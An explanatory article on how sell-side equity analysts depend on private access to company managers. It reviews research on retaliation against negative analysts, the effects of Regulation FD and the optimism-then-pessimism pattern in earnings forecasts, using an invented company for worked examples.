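# Sell-side analysts' dependence on access to company management, and what Regulation Fair Disclosure changed

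## What do sell-side analysts do, and why do they need company managers?

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank and publishes forecasts and recommendations on companies for investing clients. Most of these analysts specialise in one industry. They read company accounts, build spreadsheet models of sales, costs and profits, and talk to people who know the business. Managers usually know it best. This makes the job awkward, because an analyst who thinks poorly of a company has to publish that view and then ask the same managers for their time the next quarter. Finance researchers have studied this position for more than two decades. In October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) came into force in the US and restricted what public companies may tell selected analysts and investors before they tell everyone.

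Sell-side analysts are so called because they work for firms that sell securities and services to investors. Their main customers are mutual funds, hedge funds and other money managers, which also employ their own analysts, known as the buy side, who advise only their employer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, also describes independent analysts in its public guide *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*. These analysts typically have no tie to the firms that bring a company's shares to market, and often sell their research by subscription. Ordinary investors mostly encounter sell-side research through television and the press. A mention by a popular analyst can temporarily move a share price even when nothing about the company has changed.

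### Ratings, forecasts and the consensus

Suppose five analysts cover an invented company, Larkfield Pumps, meaning that they regularly publish research on it. Each gives the shares a recommendation, a published rating such as buy, hold or sell. Three rate the shares a buy and two rate them a hold. Changing a hold to a buy is an upgrade, and a change in the other direction is a downgrade. Brokerages do not all use the same words for their ratings ("accumulate" and "outperform" are common variants), so the SEC advises investors to read each firm's definitions and check what percentage of its ratings are buy, hold and sell.

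Each analyst also publishes an earnings forecast, an estimate of Larkfield's profit per share for a coming quarter or year. For this year the five forecasts are $2.00, $2.05, $2.10, $2.10 and $2.25. Their average, $2.10, is the consensus forecast. Investors compare the reported result with it, so if Larkfield reports $2.06, it has missed by four cents, even if it earned much more than last year. The analyst at $2.05 was off by one cent and the analyst at $2.25 by 19 cents. Researchers who compare analysts of the same company this way are measuring relative forecast accuracy. If forecasts for companies like Larkfield were too high year after year, researchers would call this optimism bias, a term that also covers ratings more favorable than the evidence supports.

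Suppose a sixth analyst starts covering Larkfield with a forecast of $1.70 and a sell recommendation. The forecast is well below the consensus, and the analyst has to accept how clients and Larkfield's managers react.

### Who pays for the research

Brokerages usually do not charge for their reports. Clients who value an analyst's work send trades to the analyst's firm, and the firm earns commissions on them. Money managers also keep budgets for research, which grew just 0.4% worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *Buy-side research budgets flatline as AI spending rises 40%* (Jakubowski, 2026).

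Very little of this money seems to reward good forecasting directly. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell‐Side Analyst Compensation at High‐Status Investment Banks?*, examined pay records from a major investment bank. Pay there rose with "All-Star" status (a place in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual rankings), contributions to investment banking, the size of the portfolio of companies an analyst covered, and recognition by the *Wall Street Journal* as a top stock picker. They found no evidence that it rose with the accuracy of earnings forecasts. Accuracy was related to who left the bank, so it may matter more for keeping the job than for pay. Bonuses made up most of analysts' pay, although the median bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, while the median salary stayed near $175,000.

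Analysts also face pressure from their employers' other businesses, because a harsh report can lose the bank a corporate client and an upbeat one can bring in trading commissions. Their dependence on managers for access is a separate pressure, which they would face even at a brokerage with no investment bank.

### How analysts reach managers

Analysts' most visible contact with managers is the earnings call, a public conference call, usually quarterly, on which executives read prepared remarks about the latest results and then take questions. Much of what is known about how companies run these calls comes from *Managing the Narrative* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2018), a survey of investor-relations officers, the staff who handle a company's dealings with analysts and investors. The survey received 610 complete responses in September 2016, a response rate of 14.5%, and 14 of the officers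 were interviewed afterwards. The average queue to ask a question held about ten sell-side analysts and four institutional investors. Only 58% of the officers said that everyone in the queue gets to ask, and 41% said that their company takes questioners in the order they arrive, so at many companies someone decides who speaks and when.

The rest of the contact is private access, which other analysts and the public do not share. Much of it happens by phone. About 82% of the officers said that their company typically holds private "call-backs" with analysts and investors after the public earnings call. The officers rated private phone calls as more important for getting the company's message to institutional investors than the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the SEC. Analysts also visit company offices, meet executives at investor conferences, and take them on "non-deal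 road shows", which are rounds of meetings with fund managers when the company has no new shares to sell.

The investor-relations officer controls most of this schedule. About 42% of those surveyed said their skill in screening outsiders' access to senior management was a very important part of how their bosses judged them. When a sell-side analyst asks for private time with executives, long experience of the company helps most. Of the officers surveyed, 81% said they would be very likely to agree if the analyst had such experience, and 70% if the analyst had considerable industry knowledge. All-Star status counted for less, and one interviewee described it as "a bit of a popularity contest". Many requests never reach an executive because officers answer a great deal themselves. One officer estimated that well over 90% of communication with analysts stops at the investor-relations desk.

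Officers also contact analysts themselves. Several told Brown and colleagues that they collect every analyst's model before results, compare the models in a spreadsheet, and call or write to analysts whose numbers look inconsistent with the company's public statements. About 80% said that reining in outlying analysts was at least somewhat important to their performance review. The sixth analyst at Larkfield, with a forecast 40 cents below the consensus, could expect a call. The call might help if the analyst has misread a footnote, but it also nudges the analyst towards the consensus, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the correction from the nudge.

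### One company's log of private contacts

Private contact between analysts and managers leaves few traces, so researchers mostly infer it from indirect signs, such as how favourable an analyst's ratings are. *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (Soltes, 2013) used direct records instead. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange and worth more than $10 billion agreed, on condition of anonymity, to have an executive assistant log every private contact between its executives and sell-side analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. To check whether the company was unusual, Soltes also interviewed four research directors at sell-side firms, who together supervised more than 800 analysts.

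The log listed 75 private interactions, 85% of them by phone and the rest at conferences and office meetings. Only 21% of them appeared in public databases or press releases. Of the 27 analysts who published estimates on the company, 16 had private contact with management during the year. Another five analysts, who covered the company's competitors but not the company itself, also spoke to management.

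Soltes then estimated what made contact in a given month more likely. The chance was 11% for an analyst a quarter of the way up the range of time spent covering the company, and 25% for one three-quarters of the way up. On the same comparison, the chance fell from 34% to 12% with years in the profession, perhaps because newcomers have more to ask. Analysts who covered fewer companies got more contact, as did All-Stars. The largest gap Soltes reported was between analysts whose banks had helped the company raise money (41%) and those whose banks had not (13%).

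Analysts with a buy rating were also about 27 percentage points more likely to have contact in a given month than those with a neutral rating, though Soltes found no similar effect for "strong buy". This may be because managers favour analysts who like the stock, or because analysts who like a stock spend more time on it. The company had an internal policy that its managers would not travel, go on road shows or join events with analysts who rated it unfavourably. None of the analysts had a negative rating. The policy could explain this, but so could good prospects for the company, and a sample with no sell ratings cannot show what would have happened to an analyst who issued one.

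Other companies put similar pressure on critical analysts by giving them more contact with management. An officer interviewed by Brown and colleagues made a point of travelling with any analyst who had a sell rating on the stock, so that the analyst would hear the company's story in eight investor meetings in a day. The officer said that sell ratings had not lasted very long.

The company imposed a blackout in the two weeks before each earnings release, and the log contains no contacts from those periods. Calls then surged right after each release. About 43% of all contacts fell within 72 hours of company news. The rest followed no announcement, and for this company they were the only way to question managers between quarterly earnings calls.

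The records give only weak support to the idea that analysts contacted managers to improve their forecasts. Soltes compared each analyst's forecast on the day of a contact with the same analyst's next update. The average error fell from 3.8% to 3.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the update came 26 days later on average, which is slow for an analyst who has just learned something new. Among forecasts that analysts revised within a week, the error fell from 4.0% to 3.4%, a small improvement that was only just statistically significant. Managers may not have had much useful information to give. Soltes cites earlier research in which companies' own forecasts beat the analysts' only about half the time.

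Private contact did give analysts material to write about, better background, and access to more people. On the public earnings call they could question four people: the chairman, the chief executive, the finance chief and the investor-relations officer. In private they reached 15, including the heads of regions and product lines, whom one research director valued because they know the details and are "less polished" when they talk. Analysts also keep their best questions for private calls, because a sharp question on a public call reveals the idea to competitors, and a hostile one embarrasses executives whose goodwill the analyst needs. Of the reports that analysts wrote in the week before or after a private contact, 63% came after it, most of those within a day.

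Regulation FD was already ten years old by then and bars managers from giving an analyst important unpublished information in such conversations. They may still share minor details, which can become valuable when the analyst combines them with other evidence. They may also review the analyst's model and correct errors of historical fact.

Analysts also bring clients and executives together, a service the trade calls corporate access. All four research directors mentioned it, and one called it central to the business model because written research had become uniform. During the year, five analysts arranged seven such events, which gave 93 investors one-on-one time with management. Those five analysts averaged 4.6 private contacts each, compared with 1.5 for the other analysts covering the company. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they took part in the public calls. This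 is a small sample from one company, but it fits the directors' view that analysts build the relationships needed for corporate access in private.

Written research has come under more pressure since. Butcher (2026), in *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research*, reported that the German bank Berenberg had cut about 30 of roughly 100 people in equity research, and that the bank mentioned its use of AI in a statement about changes to its teams. If reports get cheaper to produce, introductions to managers will probably become a larger part of what analysts have to sell.

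### What analysts say about it

Brown, Call and colleagues (2015) surveyed 365 analysts for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, a response rate of 10.9%, and followed up with 18 interviews. More than half of the analysts said that, at least five times a year, they had direct contact with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they followed. The analysts rated private communication with management as more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research, the company's recent earnings, or its latest annual and quarterly filings.

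Analysts can find conversations with managers useful even though Soltes measured only a small gain in forecast accuracy. A conversation may help them understand the company or give them material for their next report without making their forecasts more accurate. The survey records what analysts believe helps them, and about nine in ten of those invited did not answer.

The analysts ranked industry knowledge as the most important factor in their pay, well ahead of forecast accuracy, which agrees with the investment bank's records. More surprisingly, they said that a forecast or recommendation well below the consensus often raises their credibility with investing clients. This is a flattering claim for analysts to make about themselves, but it makes commercial sense, because a fund that already holds a stock learns little from another buy recommendation. The sixth analyst covering Larkfield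 may therefore find clients eager to hear the case for selling. Some of those clients will also want a meeting with Larkfield's chief executive, which Larkfield can grant or refuse.

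## Did analysts who turned negative lose information from management?

Before Regulation FD, analysts who turned negative probably did lose information from management, at least compared with analysts who turned positive. In the 1990s, researchers and journalists described companies that stopped returning analysts' calls or shut them out of meetings after a harsh report. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested these stories on nearly nine years of recommendations. They found that before the rule, analysts who upgraded a stock went on to improve their forecasts more than analysts who downgraded one. After the rule, they found no such difference. Their data don't show whether managers refused calls, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that access to management makes forecasts more accurate.

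### Reported retaliation before October 2000

When the SEC proposed Regulation FD in December 1999, it worried that analysts were shading their reports to stay on good terms with companies. Most of its evidence on this point came from newspapers, magazines and trade journals. The proposal, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*, also quoted a 1996 article by Amitabh Dugar and Siva Nathan, who wrote that it was "no secret" that companies restricted access to punish negative reports. Dugar and Nathan described companies refusing an analyst's calls, barring the analyst from mailings, conference calls and meetings, and even threatening legal action or physical harm. In the University of Washington's announcement of the 2006 study, Matsumoto also mentioned cancelled meetings and executives who refused to take an analyst's questions during a conference call.

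The SEC's only figure on retaliation came from a survey that *Business Week* reported in October 1998. Nearly a third of the 272 large US companies that responded said they would reduce communication and access if an analyst issued a sell recommendation. These answers describe intentions, and most of the companies had probably had few chances to act on them, because sell recommendations were so rare. A count of 27,700 analyst reports in October 1999, also cited by the SEC, found that nearly 70% recommended buying and just under 1% recommended selling.

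When the SEC adopted the rule in August 2000, it again expressed concern, in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), about reports that companies sometimes excluded negative analysts from calls and meetings to which they invited others. As examples of such reports, it cited the same *Business Week* story and the same article by Dugar and Nathan. It also conceded that selective disclosure was hard to measure because it doesn't happen in public. In *The Problems with Analysts*, Choi (2007) still considered the evidence of companies cutting off critics anecdotal.

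Exclusion from a conference call hurt an analyst more in the 1990s than it would today. Some companies admitted only analysts and institutional investors to their calls, so an excluded analyst missed what competitors heard live. Investors evidently found these calls informative. The SEC cited a 1999 study by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Douglas Skinner, which found that trading volume, average trade size and price volatility rose during and immediately after the calls. Companies also privately gave analysts advance word of quarterly sales or earnings. An analyst who lost that guidance would have been forecasting a number that some rivals already roughly knew.

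Mike Mayo, a bank analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston, put a sell rating on bank stocks in May 1999. The firm let him go after it merged with another investment bank, Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette. Mayo believed this was punishment for the rating, while the firm said it had preferred the other bank's analysts, according to Investment Executive's *Prudential hires bank analyst*. He later described the episode as "betting my career on a principle" in IR Impact's *Mike Mayo on bringing high finance to book* (2012). By March 19, 2002, when he testified at the hearings on investor protection that followed Enron's collapse, he was a managing director at Prudential Securities, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Accounting Reform and Investor Protection* (2003).

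Mayo's dispute with his employer is evidence about pressure from inside an investment bank, but it does not show that the banks he covered stopped talking to him. The two pressures are hard to separate because the same executives can apply both. A *Wall Street Journal* article from May 1998, quoted by the SEC, described executives who retaliated against critical analysts by restricting their access or by giving lucrative deals to a competing bank. An analyst who kept quiet might have feared either. We therefore cannot judge how much access mattered from how few sell ratings there were. A better test has to look for something that only a loss of information would change.

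### Using forecast accuracy to detect access

Researchers studying thousands of analysts cannot look up who called whom. Soltes had a log of contacts, but only for one company. Chen and Matsumoto instead looked for signs of private information in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. If a manager hints to one analyst that the consensus forecast is too high, that analyst's next forecast should be closer to the reported figure than the forecasts of analysts who got no hint. If the hints stop, the advantage should shrink.

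Chen and Matsumoto measured each analyst's forecast accuracy relative to that of other analysts covering the same company. This removes most of the effect of some companies being harder to forecast than others, and of surprises such as a strike or a sudden recession, which can make every analyst of a company wrong at once. Some analysts are also consistently better than others, so Chen and Matsumoto compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after a recommendation to keep lasting differences in skill from affecting the result.

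The invented company Larkfield Pumps illustrates the comparison. Five analysts forecast its quarterly earnings. Then Reyes downgrades the stock from buy to hold, Tan upgrades it from hold to buy, and the other three keep their ratings unchanged. All five then forecast the next quarter's earnings. The table shows how far each analyst's forecasts were from the reported earnings per share and ranks the analysts from most to least accurate.

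| Analyst | Change in rating | Error before | Rank before | Error after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | None | 1 cent | 1 | 1 cent | 1 |
| Lindqvist | None | 2 cents | 2 | 5 cents | 4 |
| Marsh | None | 3 cents | 3 | 7 cents | 5 |
| Reyes | Downgrade | 4 cents | 4 | 3 cents | 3 |
| Tan | Upgrade | 6 cents | 5 | 2 cents | 2 |

Reyes, the downgrader, moves up one place and Tan, the upgrader, moves up three, a difference of two places. At a single company this could easily be luck. If upgraders also gain more places on average across thousands of recommendations, luck becomes a poor explanation, and it starts to look as if managers were telling upgraders more than downgraders.

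Chen and Matsumoto used roughly 20,000 recommendations issued from September 1993 to June 2002, taken from the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (IBES), a database of analysts' forecasts and ratings. Matsumoto said in the University of Washington's announcement that the relative accuracy of analysts who downgraded stocks rose by significantly less than that of those who upgraded them.

The comparison is between a smaller gain and a larger one, which is why Reyes improves in the example. Reyes may have lost some help from Larkfield's managers, or may have received as much as before while Tan received extra. Chen and Matsumoto also put their conclusion in relative terms, saying their results are consistent with analysts getting more information from managers after a favourable recommendation than after an unfavourable one. For an analyst deciding whether to downgrade, the difference between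 a punishment and a missed reward may not matter much, since clients compare analysts with each other. But the result is weaker than the stories of barred doors and unreturned calls, because it would look the same if managers had never cut anyone off and had only given extra help to analysts who made favourable recommendations.

With so many recommendations, even a small average difference can be statistically significant. In the example, Reyes's gain and Tan's differ by two places, but their latest forecasts are only one cent apart, which few clients would notice. A small average could also result from a few companies cutting critics off completely while many did nothing. That is roughly what one would expect if the *Business Week* survey was right that about a third of companies would retaliate.

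The comparison could also understate how much information analysts stand to lose by turning negative. Matsumoto pointed out that analysts who expect to lose information after a negative report may decide not to issue one. The downgrades in the data come only from analysts who went ahead, and they may have had the least to lose, perhaps because they had other good sources or were never close to management.

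### When analysts revise their forecasts

Chen and Matsumoto ran a second test that does not depend on accuracy. They looked at analysts who had changed a recommendation and measured how often they then issued forecasts alone and how often they did so alongside other analysts. When Larkfield publishes its results, all five analysts revise their forecasts at about the same time because they have all read the same release. An analyst who revises in a quiet week has probably learned something the others have not. If upgraders gain private information relative to downgraders, more of their revisions should come when nobody else is revising.

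The results of this test supported those of the first, which is useful because the two measures can go wrong in different ways. Analysts can be accurate by luck, but luck would not make them publish in a quiet week. An analyst who does publish in a quiet week may have learned something new without management's help, for example by talking to Larkfield's customers, or may be responding to clients who want an update. Clients who have just bought the stock on the analyst's advice seem more likely to ask for one than clients who have just sold it.

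### Other explanations for the difference

Factors other than access could also produce these results, but the design rules out two of the simpler ones. Upgraders cannot look better merely because they follow companies that are easy to forecast, since the design compares analysts only with others who follow the same company. They also cannot look better merely because they are more skilled, since skill that stays the same cancels out between the two periods.

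Effort is harder to rule out. An analyst who downgrades a stock may lose interest in it, as may clients who have sold it. The analyst may then spend more time on other companies and let the forecasts for this one go stale. That analyst would lag behind an upgrader even if the company's managers answered every call. Starting position could matter too. In the example, Tan began in last place and could not fall further. If upgraders tend to start lower than downgraders, part of their larger gain may be a return to their usual form after a bad quarter.

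The difference disappeared after October 2000, which is evidence against both of these explanations. Regulation FD restricted what managers could say in private, but it gave analysts no new reason to keep working on stocks they had downgraded, and it didn't stop an analyst's luck from evening out. If either were the main explanation, the difference should have continued. The before-and-after comparison is therefore the best evidence that information from managers was involved.

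This evidence does not show whether the rating or the information came first, though. Suppose Larkfield's finance chief privately tells Tan that orders are recovering. Because of that news, Tan upgrades the stock and forecasts the next quarter well. Nobody has rewarded Tan for the upgrade. If managers shared good news in private more readily than bad news, which seems likely, upgraders would on average know more than downgraders even if managers never retaliated. A rule that stopped such conversations would also remove this effect, so the change after 2000 cannot separate it from favouritism.

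This alternative matters because only favouritism gives analysts a reason to bias what they publish. If managers reward friendly ratings, an analyst can get information by publishing one, and Ke and Yu (2006) proposed that analysts bias their earnings forecasts for the same purpose. If managers merely like passing on good news, a false upgrade gains the analyst nothing. The reports that the SEC collected are more useful here than the statistics, because the companies in the 1998 survey said that they would cut access in response to a sell recommendation, which puts the rating before the loss of access. Neither kind of evidence is strong alone, but together they make it likely that at least some companies treated critics worse because of what they had published.

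### Why the difference may have vanished after the rule

The simplest reading is that Regulation FD worked. Matsumoto said the evidence suggested that the rule had discouraged managers from using some of their exclusionary tactics. Elsewhere, the University of Washington's announcement more cautiously called the rule perhaps "marginally effective".

The sample covers about seven years before the rule took effect but only 20 months after it, ending in June 2002. A difference of the same size is harder to detect in a shorter period, so failing to find one after the rule is weak evidence that it had disappeared. Those 20 months also included a recession, a long fall in share prices and the collapse of Enron. Analysts who downgraded in such a market may have differed from those who had done so during the boom, and companies whose shares had fallen sharply may have been less concerned with punishing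 them.

Companies had also begun to change before the rule came into force. In a 1998 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, the trade body for investor-relations officers, 26% of responding companies said they engaged in some kind of selective disclosure, down from a higher figure in 1995, the SEC noted. By February 2000, most companies responding to another of the institute's surveys were opening at least some of their conference calls to individual investors, although the SEC thought these voluntary steps had fallen well short. Being left off the list for a call matters less if anyone can listen, so turning negative may already have become less of a disadvantage.

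A more basic difficulty is that the rule probably changed what forecast accuracy measures. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) list Chen and Matsumoto's study among several that use indirect signs of access, including others based on analysts' locations or educational ties. Each sign is useful only while access still produces it. Relative accuracy seems to have been a reasonable choice before the rule. Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast*, examined two signs that an analyst was likely to have private information, the size of the analyst's brokerage and experience with the company. Both helped to explain which analysts were relatively accurate before the rule, but neither did afterwards.

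This supports using forecast accuracy as evidence for the 1990s but weakens the case for using it in later years. If private conversations no longer did much to improve forecasts, an analyst could lose them all and still forecast as well as anyone else. The small gains in accuracy that Soltes measured a decade after the rule are consistent with this. A study based on forecast accuracy would probably have missed any effect of that company's policy against travelling with unfavourable analysts.

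Analysts continued to report retaliation. Nearly 40% of the 732 sell-side analysts who answered a survey for IR Impact's *Companies deter sell-side objectivity* (2005) had felt cut off from a company after a downgrade. They commonly complained of slower replies and of being shut out of the questions on quarterly calls. The question was not limited to recent years, so some analysts were probably remembering the 1990s, and a slow reply can just mean that the investor-relations desk is busy. Still, the survey came more than four years after the rule took effect, and the magazine described several management teams as currently at war with analysts who had downgraded them.

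The survey and Chen and Matsumoto's result can both be right. After October 2000, a company could still ignore an analyst who downgraded it, but being ignored no longer visibly worsened the analyst's forecasts. This would help an analyst whose clients cared only about forecasts, but few analysts have such clients. Clients also value introductions to executives, which a company can refuse to a critic.

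## Why would dependence on access make an analyst optimistic?

An analyst who needs information from managers has a reason to publish what managers like to read. Finance researchers first assumed that managers like high earnings forecasts. They also found that, in theory, biasing a forecast upward could make it more accurate if managers gave the analyst good enough information in return. Later studies suggested that managers prefer forecasts that start the year too high and end it slightly too low. Before Regulation FD, analysts whose forecasts followed this pattern were slightly more accurate than their competitors and slightly less likely to lose their jobs. Researchers did not observe managers giving anyone information in any of these studies.

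### Generous forecasts alongside poor ratings

Jennifer Francis and Donna Philbrick published the earliest test in 1993. They studied Value Line, a research publisher with no investment bank or brokerage business, to separate the effect of access from the pressures of banking and trading.

Value Line's reports were also useful because the analyst wrote the earnings forecast but a formula set the rating. The formula scored about 1,700 companies on their recent share prices and earnings and sorted them into five ranks, with the 100 weakest at the bottom. A report on a company the analyst knew well could therefore carry what amounted to a sell rating, whatever the analyst thought. An analyst who wanted to stay on good terms with the company's managers could still be generous in the forecast.

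The forecasts from 1987 to 1989 fit this idea. They were most optimistic for companies with sell ranks, less so for holds and least so for buys, according to *Security Analyst Independence* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2004), a monograph that Francis and Philbrick wrote with two colleagues. Francis and Philbrick concluded from further tests that slow reactions to bad news and similar habits of mind did not explain the pattern. Slow reactions could have produced it if the formula gave poor ranks to companies with disappointing earnings, because analysts' forecasts would not yet have fully reflected the bad news.

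The result did not hold up as well among analysts at ordinary brokerages. In 2002, Eames, Glover and Kennedy examined about 35,000 forecasts from 1988 to 1996 and at first also found that forecasts were more optimistic when recommendations were less favourable. The relationship reversed once they controlled for the earnings each company later reported. This does not refute the Value Line study, because an analyst at a brokerage chooses both the rating and the forecast. One who wants to please managers can avoid the sell rating, so there is no strong reason to expect an optimistic forecast to make up for an unfavourable rating. But the reversal suggests that reported earnings can distort this kind of comparison, a problem that also arose in the next round of studies.

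### Companies that are hard to forecast

Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan took a different approach in 1998. They reasoned that analysts gain most from talking to managers when public information is least helpful. Anyone can forecast a water utility's profits fairly well from its accounts, but the profits of a company that depends on a few large orders are much harder to forecast. If analysts issue optimistic forecasts to get access to managers, they should be more optimistic about companies whose profits are hard to predict.

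Forecasts were more optimistic for companies with less predictable earnings. This was true for all three measures of predictability, two based on a company's past results and one on Value Line's own predictability ranking.

Michael Eames and Steven Glover challenged this result in 2003 and repeated the objection in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias* (Eames and Glover, 2017). Suppose the consensus forecast for Larkfield Pumps is $2.10, and a factory fire cuts its earnings to $1.20. The forecast now looks far too optimistic, even though analysts weren't trying to please management. Companies that have very bad years also tend to have erratic earnings, so unpredictable earnings and apparent optimism would go together even if analysts never thought about access. When Eames and Glover controlled for the level of earnings, they found no significant link between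 predictability and optimism in Value Line's forecasts.

Their correction has its own weakness. Researchers calculate a forecast error by comparing the forecast with reported earnings, so correcting for reported earnings removes part of the error they are trying to explain. The fire, for example, both lowers Larkfield's earnings and raises the measured optimism. Gu argued in 2004 that studies of this kind should instead allow for the level of the forecast, because the analyst knew that number at the time, and the choice between the two corrections affects the results.

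### How bias can make a forecast more accurate

The usual explanation for analysts' optimism in the 1990s was that they gave up some accuracy to get information that would help them later. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, modelled analysts who accept some bias in exchange for better access to management, and showed that even the forecast with the smallest expected error can be too high on average.

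The argument depends on splitting forecast error into two parts. One is bias, the amount by which an analyst's forecasts are too high on average. The other is variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. If *b* is the bias, then

expected squared error = *b*² + variance.

If bias has no effect on what the analyst learns, the best choice is *b* = 0. But in Lim's model, a more optimistic analyst learns more from managers. Raising *b* increases the first term but reduces the second.

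Here is an invented example, with errors in cents per share. An analyst who forecasts Larkfield's earnings without bias has a variance of 100, which means a typical error of about 10 cents. Each cent of upward bias pleases Larkfield's managers enough that they share information worth 8 points of variance. The analyst therefore wants to minimise

*b*² + (100 − 8*b*).

| Upward bias (cents) | Bias squared | Remaining variance | Expected squared error |
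|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| 4 | 16 | 68 | 84 |
| 6 | 36 | 52 | 88 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The slope of the expression is 2*b* − 8, which is zero at *b* = 4, so the best forecast is four cents too high. This bias reduces the expected squared error from 100 to 84, and the typical error from 10 cents to about 9.2. The first cent of bias adds 1 to the squared error and removes 8, while the fourth adds 7 and removes 8. A fifth cent would add 9 and remove only 8, which would increase the error.

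More generally, if each cent of bias cuts the variance by *k*, the best bias is *k*/2. At a company with steady earnings, *k* might be 2, and the analyst would add only one cent of bias. At a company where managers know much that outsiders don't, *k* is larger and so is the bias. Das and colleagues reported this pattern. If managers have nothing useful to share, or share it equally with everyone, *k* is zero and the analyst does best with an unbiased forecast.

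Lim concluded that earlier studies may have been too quick to treat consistently high forecasts as evidence that analysts were irrational. In the example, the analyst's clients also benefit, because the forecast has a smaller expected error. A client who knew that the bias was exactly four cents could subtract it and reduce the expected squared error to 68, but in practice clients do not know how much each analyst is adding. The argument also applies only to forecasts of a number that the company will soon report. If an analyst publishes a buy rating to please managers, improved earnings forecasts do not make that rating better advice.

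The example assumes that managers reward bias with information, and at a steady rate. Nobody has measured *k* directly. Soltes found slight gains in accuracy, which would imply a small *k* for that company, at least after Regulation FD.

Lim's own evidence was indirect. He took each brokerage analyst's latest quarterly forecast within 90 days of the end of the quarter, from 1984 to 1996. He gauged how unpredictable a company's earnings were by how much its share price moved for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Forecasts were more optimistic for less predictable companies, as his model implied.

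Eames and Glover repeated this test and extended it to 2007, with more than 180,000 quarterly observations. They confirmed Lim's result for his own period, but found no significant link between unpredictability and optimism in 1997–2000 or in 2001–2007. When they controlled for reported earnings, the link reversed in every period, with analysts more pessimistic about unpredictable companies. When they instead controlled for the level of the forecast, as Gu recommends, Lim's result survived for 1984–1996, but the later periods still pointed towards pessimism. The support for Lim's prediction therefore depends on the years chosen and on a disputed statistical correction. His logic can still be right, because it requires only that managers reward some kind of bias, and managers may not have wanted optimism in the last weeks before results.

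### Optimistic early, slightly pessimistic late

A manager who is about to announce results does not want a high forecast, because the company has to beat it. In the 1990s, regulators and journalists alleged that companies and analysts were playing a game in which analysts began the year with optimistic forecasts, managers hinted that the numbers were too high, and analysts lowered them until the company could beat them.

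Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki tested this allegation in *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, a 2001 working paper that a journal published in revised form in 2004. They studied forecasts of annual earnings from 1983 to 1998, taking the median forecast for each company in each of the 12 months before it announced its results. A year ahead, forecasts were too high by an average of 0.9% of the share price, or about 27 cents on a $30 share. The typical error was smaller, about 8 cents, because a few very large misses pulled up the average. Forecasts then fell as the announcement approached.

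Before 1992, analysts' forecasts came down to roughly the right level or stayed a little high. From 1992 onwards, they fell slightly too low. In the last month before results, the median forecast for a $30 share was about 1 cent too low in 1992–1994 and 1.5 cents too low in 1995–1998. These errors are tiny, but a company needs only one cent to beat a forecast. In the later period, the share of companies whose forecast was too low was 22 percentage points higher than the share whose forecast was too high.

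Suppose analysts begin the year expecting Larkfield to earn $2.30 a share. By the week before the results they expect $2.08, and Larkfield reports $2.10. The press reports that Larkfield beat expectations, although it earned 20 cents less than analysts had expected at the start of the year.

This is especially useful to managers who want to sell shares. Many companies forbid executives to trade during the two months or so before results, when executives are most likely to know something investors do not. By 1997, about 80% of companies had formal blackout periods, according to research Richardson and colleagues cite. Executives therefore do much of their selling just after an announcement. Companies also tend to issue new shares then. Other studies Richardson and colleagues cite found that investors reward a company for beating the latest forecast no matter how analysts arrived at it, and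 that missing a forecast lowers the share price more than beating it by the same amount raises it.

Optimism early in the year helps the same sellers. When Larkfield's executives sell shares just after it reports, the company has beaten last year's forecast and analysts are publishing generous forecasts for the next year, both of which support the price. The executives get both benefits only if forecasts start the year high and end it low enough for the company to beat.

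The date of the change also fits this explanation. In May 1991 the SEC relaxed a rule that had made executives wait six months after exercising stock options before they could sell the shares and keep the profit. The six months now ran from the date the company granted the options, so many executives could exercise and sell on the same day. Options were also becoming a much larger part of their pay. Between 1980 and 1994, the average value of chief executives' option grants rose 683%, compared with 97% for salary and bonus.

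Richardson and colleagues also found that the switch from optimism to pessimism was strongest where the company or its insiders sold shares after the results. Executives might also sell more after an unplanned pleasant surprise, but that is less likely to explain why forecasts at these companies started too high and then fell below the eventual result. Still, the study used the median forecast for each company, so it cannot show whether the analysts who cooperated got anything in return.

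### What Ke and Yu found

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, followed individual analysts from January 1983 to June 2000, just before Regulation FD. Their annual data covered 7,871 analysts and had 228,904 observations, each for one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. They also ran their tests on a smaller set of quarterly forecasts.

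They compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of the year with the earnings the company later reported. They counted a forecast as optimistic if it was above reported earnings and pessimistic if it was equal to or below them. That gave four patterns. The last column of the table shows how much more or less accurate each group was than the rarest one, after adjusting for other differences between analysts.

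| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of observations | Difference in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | 26% | +5.1 points |
| Optimistic | Optimistic | 34% | −3.1 points |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | 31% | No reliable difference |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | 9% | Comparison group |

Testing all four patterns at once made sense because earlier researchers had disagreed about what managers want. Only the analysts who moved from optimism to pessimism had a clear advantage. Analysts who were optimistic all year did worst, although they should have done best if managers simply liked high forecasts. Analysts who were pessimistic all year did less well than those who switched, although they should have done as well if managers cared only about beating the final forecast.

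The accuracy score ranks each analyst's last forecast on a scale from 0 (least accurate) to 100 (most accurate). With five analysts covering Larkfield, the scores would be 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. Ke and Yu adjusted for several things that affect accuracy, including the analyst's experience with the company and how long before the results the analyst made the last forecast.

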